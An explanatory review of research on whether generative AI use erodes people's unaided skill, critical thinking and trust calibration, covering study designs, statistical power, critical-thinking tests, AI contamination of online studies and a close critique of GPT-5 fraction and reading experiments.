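# How AI use affects human critical thinking, skill and trust, and how the effects are measured

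## Which human capacities could AI use change, and how?

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT can write, summarise, calculate and advise. People who use them do less of this work themselves, and psychologists, educators and engineers have asked how this affects people over time. AI use could weaken, strengthen or have no effect on each of three capacities: skill at working unaided, critical thinking (judging claims, evidence and arguments before accepting them), and trust calibration (how closely a person's trust in a system matches its reliability).

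ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to OpenAI figures reported in December 2026 by the Chinese outlet DoNews in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿*. The worry that such tools erode human skill or judgment is much older than chatbots, and most of its vocabulary comes from research on autopilots and chemical plants. Governments publish frameworks for managing AI risk, and AI companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the severe risks a company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Whether these documents cover a slow loss of human skill or judgment is a separate question from whether the loss happens.

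### Three capacities in one task

Suppose a manager in a city transport office asks an analyst whether a new timetable has cut bus delays. An AI system drafts the report from the office's spreadsheets, and the draft reads well. According to the draft, delays fell by 12% in the two months after the change, so the city should extend the timetable to every route. The analyst has an hour to check the draft and sign it.

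Her unaided skill is her ability to pull the records, work out the change in delays and write the report without the system. Her unaided performance is how well she does this, and her aided performance is how well she does it with the system available. The two performances can differ greatly.

She is thinking critically when she notices that the two months were July and August. Schools were closed and the roads were emptier, so delays might have fallen under any timetable. Even if the arithmetic is correct, the data may not support the recommendation.

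How she spends her hour depends on trust calibration, which is how well her trust matches the system's reliability. Suppose the system copies figures accurately but often gets causes wrong. If her trust follows that pattern, she skims the figures and spends her time on the causal claim. A colleague who trusts the system completely checks only for typos before signing the draft. Another who trusts none of it recomputes every number, runs out of time and discards a draft that was mostly right.

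A person can have one of these capacities without the others. A skilled statistician may trust a system too much, and a sceptic may be unable to calculate a percentage. But the capacities also depend on each other. The analyst needs skill to notice that 12% looks too high, because she has to know roughly what such figures usually are. To learn how reliable the system is, she has to catch some of its errors, which takes both skill and the willingness to look. Checking is also practice, so she gets less practice when she checks less. A loss in one capacity could therefore affect the others. An analyst who no longer computes delays could lose her sense of which figures are plausible, catch fewer errors, and come to think the system is better than it is.

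Critical thinking involves both an ability and a disposition, and AI could affect them differently. An analyst with the ability can find the flaw in a comparison when a manager asks whether anything is wrong with it. The disposition is the tendency to ask that question unprompted, even when a draft looks finished. Someone could keep the ability for years after losing the disposition, and an exam that tells people to find the flaw in an argument would not detect this loss.

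### Losing a skill, never gaining it, and only seeming to gain it

Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a person already had. AI use can also keep a person from acquiring a skill in the first place, by doing the work that would have taught it. An analyst who has spent fifteen years building reports without AI is at risk of deskilling, whereas a trainee who has never written one without AI doesn't have the skill yet and may not learn it.

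In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) considered both cases in industrial plants where a control system runs the process and a human operator watches, ready to take over. She argued that an experienced operator who only watches may become an inexperienced one, since physical skills deteriorate without use. She also worried about the next generation. The automated plants of her day had former manual operators as monitors and were "riding on their skills", but later operators would not have those skills. In medicine this second problem is now called never-skilling, a term that Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) take up in *When AI performs, what remains?*, their review of generative AI at work.

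To show deskilling, a researcher needs to know how good people were before they used AI, while showing that people failed to acquire a skill requires comparing them with similar people who learned without AI. A withdrawal test, in which people who have worked with AI do similar tasks after it is removed, can provide evidence of either, depending on who takes it and when.

Another problem for learners is that improvement during practice may not last. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as relatively permanent changes in knowledge or behaviour that support retention (still having it later) and transfer (being able to use it in a new setting). It defines performance as what an observer can measure during practice or straight after it, which fluctuates for many temporary reasons.

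Learning can occur without an improvement in performance, and performance can improve without lasting learning. Someone who takes the bus to work every day learns the route but may not show it until they have to drive. A swimmer who practices one stroke for twenty minutes before moving on to the next may improve quickly during the session but retain less than a swimmer who keeps switching strokes and looks worse in practice. Soderstrom and Bjork say that the practice conditions that produce the most errors are often those that produce the most learning. They also warn that learners tend to take smooth practice as proof of progress.

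Performance during practice doesn't reliably show what someone has learned, and this is nearly all of the difficulty in judging how AI use affects skill. A trainee who writes ten good reports with AI performs very well during practice and has good reason to feel that the job is going well, but we don't know whether the trainee has learned to write reports. A poor first attempt without AI wouldn't settle the question either, because it is also performance on one occasion.

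### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude or belief about how far a person can depend on a system. Reliance is what the person does, such as accepting or rejecting an AI's output. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, separated the two to resolve confusion among writers who had variously defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or the state of being at risk. In their model, beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances permit.

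How much people rely on AI often depends on circumstances as well as trust. An analyst may distrust an AI-written draft but sign it because a meeting starts in five minutes, or trust it completely but check every line because her office requires it. Workload and confidence in one's own ability also change reliance without changing trust. A survey of how much people trust AI therefore measures something different from a log of which suggestions they accepted, and the results can disagree.

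Reliance can go wrong in two ways. Over-reliance is accepting output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting output that is right. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, called nearly the same pair misuse and disuse. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills refused to use automated controllers and put the gains from them at risk.

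Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a function without considering how that affects human performance. The term is useful because it draws attention to conditions that users don't choose, such as the analyst's one-hour limit.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. It is one of several causes of over-reliance. Someone who accepts a wrong answer on a subject they know nothing about has over-relied, but this may not be automation bias, because they may have had no contrary evidence or judgment to set aside.

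Lee and See describe poor calibration as overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust when it falls short. They add two refinements, resolution and specificity, that matter a good deal for chatbots. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. When it is poor, a large change in what the system can do produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions or to the system as a whole. When specificity is poor, a person whose average level of trust is exactly right may still trust a chatbot's causal claims too much and its figures too little.

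### How AI use could weaken the capacities

Most of the proposed mechanisms start from cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the mind to reduce the mental work of a task. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) gives everyday examples, such as tilting the head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder for an appointment. People offload constantly and usually benefit from it.

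Fan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction*, apply Risko and Gilbert's model of the process to generative AI. It runs as a loop:

1. A person comes to a task with beliefs and memories about the aid ("it improved my last essay", "it made things up in the literature review").
2. The person weighs their own ability at this task against the aid's.
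3. They choose to do the work alone, share it or hand it over.
4. The result feeds back into the beliefs, and the next round starts from there.

This loop is not harmful in itself, but Fan and colleagues see a problem when people hand over the planning, monitoring and judging along with the work. They call this metacognitive offloading, where metacognition means monitoring and steering one's own thinking. For example, when a student asks AI for the essay plan, then for the evidence, then for a verdict on the draft, nobody is carrying out the loop's second step.

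*Lost practice* is the simplest mechanism. When AI takes over some steps of a job, the person practises them less and gets less feedback on them. Bainbridge gave two reasons why this should affect thinking as well as manual control. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they develop working knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and seeing whether it worked. Taking advice from a computer does not help, since the operator gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'". Operators also have to take over when something has gone wrong, so someone out of practice faces an unusual case that requires more than average skill.

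This argument applies only when the delegated step was teaching the person something or keeping a skill fresh. An analyst who computes her five-thousandth percentage probably learns nothing from it, and may keep the skill for years without doing another. How quickly an unused skill fades has to be measured.

*Expecting instant answers* affects how much effort people make. In the offloading loop, people hand more work to AI when their own ability seems weaker or more laborious to use, and an aid that replies in seconds makes almost any unaided effort seem laborious. Being stuck on a problem for twenty minutes used to be an ordinary part of solving it, but now it seems like a waste of time, so people ask AI sooner. They might also give up sooner when no AI is available, though this last step is speculative because a habit formed with one tool would have to carry over to other work. If it does,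 people lose persistence, but their knowledge may be intact.

*Fluent text* could lower the urge to check. In a colleague's draft, clumsy prose often goes with hasty thinking, so a reader has some reason to treat polish as a sign of care. AI text is polished whether or not its content is sound, so its polish is not a sign of care. Fan and colleagues suggest that people who repeatedly see polished but shallow output may stop outlining, questioning themselves and cross-checking sources. They also describe an effect on self-assessment. After several rounds with the AI, a student has a clear, well-argued conclusion and credits the clarity to their own understanding. The student then has misplaced confidence in their own understanding as well as in the text.

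*Trust that reduces checking* depends on a track record, whereas fluent text can make a reader less critical on first reading. When a system performs well for months, users trust it more and check it less, which is often sensible. Suppose a report contains 60 figures and each takes two minutes to verify. If one figure in 20 is wrong, two hours of checking turn up three errors. If one in 600 is wrong, finding a single error takes about 20 hours, and a reasonable person might check only the most important figures. A drop in checking is therefore not evidence of harm in itself, but it becomes a problem when it is larger than the system's reliability and the stakes of an error justify.

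Bainbridge thought that operators will not monitor an automatic system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time, even if their job requires it. She also found it odd that a plant installs the system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. Trust based on experience depends on the errors a person has noticed, so to someone who has stopped checking, a run of errors feels the same as a run of correct answers.

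### How AI use could strengthen them

AI use can also build skill. Riva and colleagues list "scaffolding and feedback" alongside lost practice as hypothesized mechanisms. Scaffolding is temporary support that lets learners do what they cannot yet do alone, and that fades as they improve. For example, the trainee tries to work out the change in delays, the AI points out that the comparison mixes weekdays with weekends and explains why this matters, and the trainee tries again. Bainbridge said that working knowledge needs use and feedback. In many jobs feedback is slow or never comes, so the trainee might otherwise wait a year to learn that the recommendation was wrong, or never find out. An AI that explains and corrects within seconds could supply more feedback in a week than a busy supervisor does in a year. For this to build skill, the feedback must be correct and the trainee must make the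 attempts.

AI use could also change people's capacities by freeing time and mental effort. People have limited working memory, and Fan and colleagues distinguish the load from the task itself, the load from bad materials or instructions, and the effort of organising and connecting ideas, which is the part that builds knowledge. If AI untangles a badly written document, the reader has more capacity left to compare claims and test assumptions. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (2021) raises the same possibility for memory, that people might use the resources freed by offloading to learn. But the analyst could spend her saved hour on the next report instead of the summer holidays problem.

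Calibration can also improve, because in Risko and Gilbert's loop the outcome of each decision corrects the beliefs behind the next. A user who checks regularly learns where the system fails and stops checking where it does not. If a user never checks, the same loop leads to misplaced trust.

Some would object that unaided skill is the wrong thing to care about. People have always used tools to think, and the philosopher Andy Clark, whom Riva and colleagues cite, counts such tools as part of a hybrid thinking system. On that view, testing the analyst without her AI is a bit like testing an accountant without a spreadsheet. Riva and colleagues accept that delegating a subtask can extend what a person can do, and they don't want to preserve every skill. They ask how much a skill matters and how much harm losing it would do when the system fails. By that standard, the analyst can probably give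 up formatting tables. She has more reason to keep her sense of whether 12% is plausible, since she uses it every time she checks the system's work.

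## How can a loss of skill or critical thinking be detected?

Suppose the analysts in the transport office have used AI for a year, and their director wants to know whether they have become worse at working without it. One test can't settle this, because a single score doesn't show what an analyst could do before or what she would have learned in a year without AI. Nobody can observe that year, so researchers use data from other people or other periods to estimate how she would have done. Much of the argument over this evidence is about whether those estimates are reliable.

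### What each study design can prove

| Design | What a result can show | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| One-off survey | Whether heavier AI users score lower at one moment | Reverse causation: weaker thinkers may use AI more |
| Before-and-after comparison | Whether unaided performance changed after AI arrived | Time trends: other things changed too |
| Withdrawal test | How people perform soon after losing AI | Surprise at removal |
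| Randomised trial with a delayed unaided test | Whether access to AI caused a difference that lasts | Hidden AI use by the control group |
| Long-term panel | How the same people's skills change over years | Drop-out |

In a one-off survey, researchers ask people how much they use AI and measure their thinking at the same time. If heavy users score lower, AI may have weakened their thinking, or people who dislike effortful thinking may use AI more. Age, education and type of job could also produce the same pattern. Gerlich's survey of 666 people, included in a review by Riva and colleagues, found that cognitive offloading statistically accounted for the link between AI use and low scores. Because the survey measured all three at the same time, this is still a correlation and doesn't show which caused which.

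A before-and-after comparison can show that a decline followed the adoption of AI, but other changes over the same period, such as new staff or harder assignments, could also have caused it. Budzyń and colleagues found that endoscopists detected growths in fewer unaided colonoscopies after their centres adopted AI. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), critics objected that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection. Also, once people use AI for most of their work, the cases they still handle without it may be unusual.

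In a withdrawal test, a drop in performance after AI is removed is weak evidence of skill loss by itself, because the AI was doing part of the work. It is more useful to compare participants' unassisted performance with that of people who never had AI. The tasks in the two stages also have to match, so *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) used similar problem-solving games for both. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), Aysa Fan describes an attempt without matched tasks, in which 181 university students scored well above their supervised exam results on assignments with AI available. Fan could not attribute the gap to AI because the assignments and exams also differed in format, stakes and timing.

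Surprise can make a loss of skill harder to detect. Someone who loses the AI halfway through a session may be annoyed, or may have planned the work around having it. Riva and colleagues warn that a drop in performance immediately after removal may reflect motivation or adjustment rather than lost skill. Researchers can announce the removal in advance, allow a warm-up and test again some days later. If performance recovers after a twenty-minute warm-up, the skill was probably still there.

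A randomised trial deals with reverse causation and time trends together, because chance decides who gets AI and both groups live through the same period. Fan wants the outcome test to be unaided, to come after a delay, and to include new kinds of problem as well as familiar ones. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, give a formal definition of what such a trial should estimate, which they call the skilling effect:

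skilling effect = average outcome for people who had AI until now and have just lost it − average outcome for people who never had it

Many trials can't estimate loss of skill. Some randomise each decision, so that a doctor has AI for one patient and not for the next. By the time the doctor decides without AI, using it may already have changed their habits. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with repeated exposure. They propose randomising both when people gain the AI and when they lose it, while some people always have it and others never do. Researchers can then compare people who have just lost AI with people who never had it, and new users with experienced ones. However, fewer people contribute to each comparison, and the method assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial, which is unlikely for a chatbot.

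A randomised experiment measures the full effect of AI only if the control group doesn't use it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) estimates that 13% of its control group used AI anyway. The study had direct evidence for 6%, and another 7% left the experiment's page and had a sudden jump in word count. AI use in the two groups differed by about 70 percentage points instead of 100, so a true effect of 6 points would show up as roughly 4.

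Cheating on the final test is worse than cheating during practice because it raises scores directly. People who have spent months with AI may also be the most tempted to cheat, which would hide the loss the researchers are looking for.

Preventing study participants from using AI now takes some work. For *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), researchers had to switch off the AI features in Google search and block the main AI sites, and they acknowledged that this no longer resembled how students normally search. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) used supervised computers, and proctors noted any use of forbidden tools.

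A long-term panel tests the same people repeatedly, and it is the only one of these designs that can follow a loss over several years. *Identifying, Evaluating, and Mitigating Risks of AI Thought Partnerships* (Oktar, Collins and colleagues, 2025) suggests assessing professionals at regular intervals both with and without AI. A panel usually lacks random assignment, so it shares some of the problems of surveys, although comparing people with their own earlier scores reduces them. A bigger problem is that the people who depend most on AI may refuse the unaided tests, in which case the remaining participants' scores would show little loss.

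This has already happened in a related trial by the research organisation METR (2026), which measured how much AI speeds up software developers by randomly assigning each task to be done with or without AI. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the no-AI tasks. METR concluded that its data gave an unreliable signal. A study of skill would need the same developers to take tests without AI for years.

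AI companies' usage logs cover millions of conversations, as Fan points out, but they can't show a loss of skill or critical thinking because they record only what people produced with AI, not what they could later do alone.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two groups of trainee analysts take a test without AI. Only one group then works with AI for a year, after which both groups take an equally hard test, again without AI.

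| | Start | After a year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI group | 60 | 66 | +6 |
| Control group | 60 | 72 | +12 |

The method called difference-in-differences subtracts one group's change from the other's:

effect of AI = (66 − 60) − (72 − 60) = −6

The AI group learned 6 points less than it would have without AI, but it lost no skill. The effect of AI could be negative even if every trainee had improved over the year. A before-and-after study of the AI group alone would show a gain of 6 points, which someone might credit to AI. A study with only the final test would show the group 6 points behind the trainees without AI, which someone might mistake for deskilling.

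Deskilling would instead appear as a fall from the starting score. For example, experienced analysts might start at 60, and the AI group might then fall to 54 while the control group stays at 60. The effect is again −6, so this number can't distinguish losing a skill from never acquiring it. Wang and Baiocchi take any negative skilling effect to suggest deskilling, but a reader also needs the starting scores to tell which of the two happened.

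The calculation assumes that without AI both groups would have improved equally. If the control group's office also hired an excellent trainer that year, part of the 6-point difference is due to the trainer. Random assignment makes such differences between groups less likely when the groups are large. Without random assignment, researchers can check whether both groups were improving at the same rate before AI was introduced. They can also compare tasks instead of people. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compared maths problems that students can easily hand to a chatbot with graph problems that are harder to hand over.

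### How many cases a study needs

Even a well-designed study can miss a real loss of skill or critical thinking if its sample is too small. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and use a 5% significance level, which means a 5% chance of detecting a change when there is none.

Suppose professionals working unaided find a problem in 28% of cases before AI arrives, and researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 22%. The number of cases needed in each period is approximately

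n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.28 and p₂ is 0.22. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Filling in the numbers gives

n = 7.84 × (0.2016 + 0.1716) ÷ 0.0036 ≈ 810

This treats every case as independent, but 40 cases from one professional resemble each other more than 40 cases from 40 professionals. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the share of all the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between professionals. With m cases per professional, the required number grows by a factor called the design effect:

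design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + 39 × 0.02 = 1.78

So the study needs about 810 × 1.78, or roughly 1,450, cases per period, from about 36 professionals. Even a correlation of 0.02 nearly doubles the number of cases needed. If the same professionals appear in both periods, the stable differences between them cancel out and the number falls back towards 810, unless some of them change much more than others.

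Ignoring the clustering, a study with only 200 cases per period would miss this 6-point fall about 70% of the time. A finding of "no significant change" from a study that size is therefore weak evidence that skills did not decline. The observed fall would have to be at least about 8.5 points to be statistically significant, so any study that size that did detect the fall would overestimate it.

Detecting smaller effects takes far more data. A fall from 28% to 25% requires about 3,400 cases per period, before accounting for clustering. For studies of students in ordinary courses, Fan recommends planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations and expects this to require thousands of participants. Fan also cites a review of 56 studies that found only 21% met minimum requirements for statistical power.

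### Tests of critical thinking

Researchers can measure a skill like finding growths in a colon by counting successes. Critical thinking has no such obvious score, and the available tests measure different parts of it.

The Cognitive Reflection Test is meant to measure whether people override their first response, using short questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one question from the version that *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* (2026) used, people must work out the chance that a fair coin lands heads at least once in three flips. The answer is 87.5%, because the chance of three tails is one in eight. Someone who never learned probability may get this wrong however long they reflect, and critics have long argued that the test largely measures numerical ability.

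A later version, CRT2, uses less arithmetic. For example, Emily's father has three daughters and the first two are called April and May, so what is the third one called? (Emily, although many people think of June.)

Many people have already seen riddles like this. In *The Behavioural Reflection Test*, Weatherhead, Salim and colleagues (2026) gave CRT2 to 471 adults online and found that between 41% and 75% had seen any given item before, depending on the item. People scored about 0.17 points higher for each item they had seen. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the test less useful for predicting behaviour, but it complicates testing the same people before and after a year of AI use. The test is also very short, and its internal consistency, a measure of how well the items agree with each other on a scale up to 1, was 0.53 in this sample, which is low enough to make a small change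 hard to detect.

The Watson-Glaser test, which employers use in hiring, is longer and closer to office work. People read short statements and judge inferences, assumptions and arguments. In an item in its style, they might read that the city should add buses because traffic is getting worse, then decide whether this assumes that more buses reduce traffic. *PAUSE* (Alam, 2026) describes the test as paid, generic and older than language models. Like any exam in which people are told to look for flaws, it also can't show whether they would look unprompted.

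The psychologist Diane Halpern's Critical Thinking Assessment partly avoids this problem by using everyday scenarios with open answers. In one, a report finds that teenagers who smoke more get lower grades, and suggests that preventing smoking would improve grades. People write what they think of this suggestion, then choose from a list of responses. The written part shows whether they come up with the objection themselves, and the list shows whether they recognise it. However, scoring the written answers takes time and judgment.

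Weatherhead and colleagues built the Behavioural Reflection Test to assess what people would do in two scenarios. In one, a friend forwards alarming customer reviews of a restaurant three hours before a birthday dinner there. Professional critics like the place, and the deposit is non-refundable. In the other, a health influencer attacks a medicine that a doctor has prescribed. People write at least 150 words on what they would do and why. The test has no right answers to memorise, and the median time was just under 12 minutes.

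Among 473 adults, those who did better on a new set of trick questions were more likely to plan certain checks, such as phoning a restaurant or consulting official guidance on a medicine, but their decisions did not differ from those of lower scorers. So the test seems to measure a tendency to verify, which is close to what researchers want to know about AI users. But the instructions prompt people to mention any checks they would make, so the test doesn't quite show whether they would think of checking unprompted. High scorers also wrote more, and longer answers named more sources. Three language models coded the answers, and Weatherhead and colleagues say future work should compare their coding with independent human coding. The researchers have not yet tested what happens when someone takes the test twice.

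### Self-reports, persistence and brain recordings

Self-report scales are the most common instruments because they cost the least. The Need for Cognition scale measures how much people enjoy effortful thinking, using 18 statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems". Its correlation with CRT2 was only 0.18 in Weatherhead and colleagues' sample, so people who say they like thinking are only slightly better at catching trick questions. Alam's PAUSE, a self-check about AI habits, has items that begin "In the last two weeks, how often did you ...". It also includes a short task in which people pick the main flaw in a research claim, with "the conclusion seems sound" as one option. Alam states that there is no evidence that PAUSE is reliable or valid.

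People may not report their AI use accurately. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), some participants' accounts after the study did not match the usage logs. Reports of thinking less are also hard to interpret. An analyst who has AI format her tables puts in less effort, but her judgment may be as good as before.

Skip rates and time on task are behavioural measures of persistence, meaning how long people keep trying before they give up. Both are simple to record but easy to misread. Participants who get the same pay either way have a good reason to skip a hard puzzle, especially if the experiment has just taken the AI away. Short times can mean that participants gave up, but also that they were more skilled or secretly used a chatbot. Looking at time and accuracy together helps, because a quick answer suggests giving up only if it is wrong. Skip rates are more informative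 if participants lose something by skipping.

Some researchers record brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), using electrodes on the scalp. In a 54-person study summarised by Alam, Kosmyna and colleagues found weaker connectivity between brain regions in those who wrote essays with ChatGPT. This is roughly what one would expect when people do less of the writing, and it doesn't show that they have become less able to write. Lower activity can also be a sign of expertise. Weaker connectivity would be evidence of a loss only if it appeared during later unaided work and alongside worse performance on that work.

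### What AI does to online testing

Much of this research uses participants recruited online. They can now use AI to answer, which can invalidate a test of unaided thinking. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* distinguishes full delegation, in which an AI agent completes the whole study, from partial mediation, in which a person consults AI while answering.

How often participants in online studies use AI to write their answers depends heavily on the platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people in mid-2025 and estimated that under 10% did so on the recruitment site Prolific, but over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Asking participants not to use AI helps only sometimes. Xu and Malkin detected no AI use on Prolific after they asked. But *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*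 (2025) cites a crowdsourced task in which up to 24% ignored the request.

Estimates of how many online survey responses come from fully automated AI agents conflict. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed AI-detection tests, compared with 2.4% of humans tested in person. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that has found no such infiltration so far. The study's lead author works for Prolific, which has an interest in the result, though the company's checker classified all 249 test surveys correctly.

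Cost is no longer much of a barrier to using AI agents to complete surveys. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine agents complete a survey 40 times each. The cost per survey ranged from the electricity alone to $1.81. No single check caught all the agents. Written answers best separated agents from humans as groups, but it is harder to judge whether an individual answer came from an agent. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that the accuracy of standard AI-text detectors fell towards chance when agents imitated a particular respondent. Combining several behavioural traces worked better.

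To detect or prevent AI use during a test, researchers can log keystrokes, block pasting or force the survey into full-screen mode, as in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), but a participant with a phone can get past all three. Supervised testing is safer. Even before chatbots, people scored 0.20 standard deviations higher on unsupervised ability tests than on supervised ones, according to a 2020 analysis of 49 studies cited in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026). This gap is as large as the effects Fan advises researchers to plan for, so an unsupervised test could completely hide a real loss of that size.

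### Is unaided performance the right thing to measure?

All of these designs end with people working without AI. Some would say this is the wrong test because AI is nearly always available. The usual comparison is with calculators, which led people to give up some mental arithmetic that few of them miss. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes the field evidence for AI deskilling as thin and sets it against "a large contrary meta-analytic prior from previous technologies". Andy Clark's extended mind view goes further and counts the tool as part of the thinker.

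Riva and colleagues allow for this but still assess the person and the human–AI system separately. They treat this as a choice about what to measure, without making a claim about where thinking ends. Researchers can then find that the pair has improved while the person has got worse, which would not be visible in a single score.

People's own skill matters partly because AI sometimes fails, and it matters most where work can't wait. An analyst can finish her report tomorrow or switch to another provider, but a surgeon in the middle of an operation can't. Riva and colleagues mention customer-support agents who kept part of their productivity gains during AI outages. However, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cautions against relying on real disruptions to test what people can do without AI, because a system change or an unusually difficult task can cause both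 the disruption and the poor performance.

The need to check AI output is a better reason, since it applies even when AI is always available. The analyst needs her own skill to catch the errors in an AI draft, whereas a calculator is almost always right and a rough estimate catches most typing slips. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* proposes a trial for teams that use an automated checking tool. Researchers would measure each team's expertise, introduce the tool to the teams in random order, and later remove it to see how well people perform without it. They could plant errors in the work so that they know what there is to find.

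This reply depends on how far checking a report requires the same skill as writing one, which is not obvious. An editor can find a flaw in an argument she could not have written. If people can lose one skill and keep the other, a test in which they write a report from scratch could exaggerate the loss of their ability to check, or miss it. The director of the transport office might learn more by giving the analysts an AI draft that treats July and August as ordinary months, without telling them that anything is wrong, and seeing who notices.

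## Do people do worse without AI after working with it?

In several short experiments, people who had just worked with AI did worse without it than people who never had it. But the gap was small in the largest of these, and some other experiments found no gap or even a benefit. Nearly all the experiments tested people within minutes of losing the AI, so they can't show whether anyone permanently lost a skill.

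### Fractions and reading with GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States recruited through Prolific.

In Experiment 1, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, which ranged from 3/5 + 1/4 to sums with three steps. For the first 12 problems, a randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. GPT-5 already had each problem and its solution, so people could get the solution by typing "answer?". Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. The instructions had mentioned that the chatbot would be missing for some problems, but not which ones. People could skip any problem, and after a wrong answer they saw the correct solution.

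Experiment 2 repeated this with 667 people and added a short pretest. Experiment 3 used reading comprehension instead, and 201 people answered five practice questions and three test questions. Each question gave two short texts and asked how the author or researchers in one would respond to the other. In one test question, an analyst's model shows that a new bus lane would slow most commuters in its first year, and two economists argue that such studies cover too short a period. The right answer is that the economists would ask the analyst to check whether the delays last.

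| | People analysed | Test problems solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (fractions) | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2 (fractions) | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Experiment 3 (reading) | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in skipping in Experiment 2 (p = 0.24). Out of three test problems, the AI group solved about half a problem fewer per person in Experiment 1, and about one problem fewer for every five or six people in Experiment 2.

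### Why Experiment 1 overstates the effect

To exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. They also dropped anyone who failed an attention check. Control participants had to solve the three problems themselves, but participants with GPT-5 could copy the answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 controls (26%) and only 6 of the 191 AI users (3%). The AI group therefore kept weak participants like those removed from the control group.

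A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that none of the 49 excluded people would have solved any of the test problems. Putting them back gives

control group: 74% × 120 ÷ 163 ≈ 54%

AI group: 57% × 185 ÷ 191 ≈ 55%

and the gap is gone. This assumption is too harsh, since some of the excluded controls would have solved something. But it means that Experiment 1 can't establish on its own that AI did any harm.

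Liu and colleagues point out this problem and fix it in Experiment 2. Everyone did three easy problems before anyone had AI, and the researchers excluded only those who solved none of them or failed the attention check. This removed 12% of the AI group and 13% of the controls. The controls also had a sidebar showing worked solutions they had already seen, and they lost it before the test, just as the AI users lost GPT-5.

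With these changes, the gap fell from 17 points to 6 points (0.20 standard deviations), with a confidence interval of about 1 to 12 points. Among people who had solved all three pretest problems, the AI group solved 78% of the test and the control group solved 85%, although the published counts for this check are off by a few people.

Experiment 2 also has two weaknesses that favour the controls, so the effect of AI on skill with fractions may be smaller than 6 points. First, the instructions "highly encourage" the controls to use pen and paper and to take their time, but give the AI group no such advice. Someone with a page of working in front of them is better prepared for the three test problems. Second, one of those problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already come up in practice. Most controls had worked on it, while many AI users had probably just asked for the answer, so the test partly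 measures memory of that problem.

The reading experiment also excluded people based on a pretest, but it lost similar shares of both groups, so its 13-point gap doesn't have the flaw of Experiment 1. With 168 people, though, the true gap could be from about 3 to 22 points.

### Did asking for answers cause the drop?

After Experiment 2, the AI group reported how they had used the chatbot. The 61% who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the controls.

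Participants chose whether to ask the AI for hints or answers, so the results don't show that asking for hints protects people. Someone who wants to finish the study quickly will probably ask for answers and then rush through the test, even if the AI has no effect on them.

The other 12% of the group show how large such differences between people can be. They said they had not used the chatbot, and according to the logs, most of them never sent it a message. They solved 89% of the test problems, 12 percentage points more than the controls. Neither group had used AI, so AI use can't explain the gap. There were only 37 of them, so some of the gap may be luck, but people who choose not to use an available chatbot are probably unusually keen or unusually good at fractions.

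Liu and colleagues note that the groups had similar pretest scores and say the comparison is not necessarily causal. The pretest was three one-step problems at the start, so it is a poor measure of how someone copes with harder problems once they are bored.

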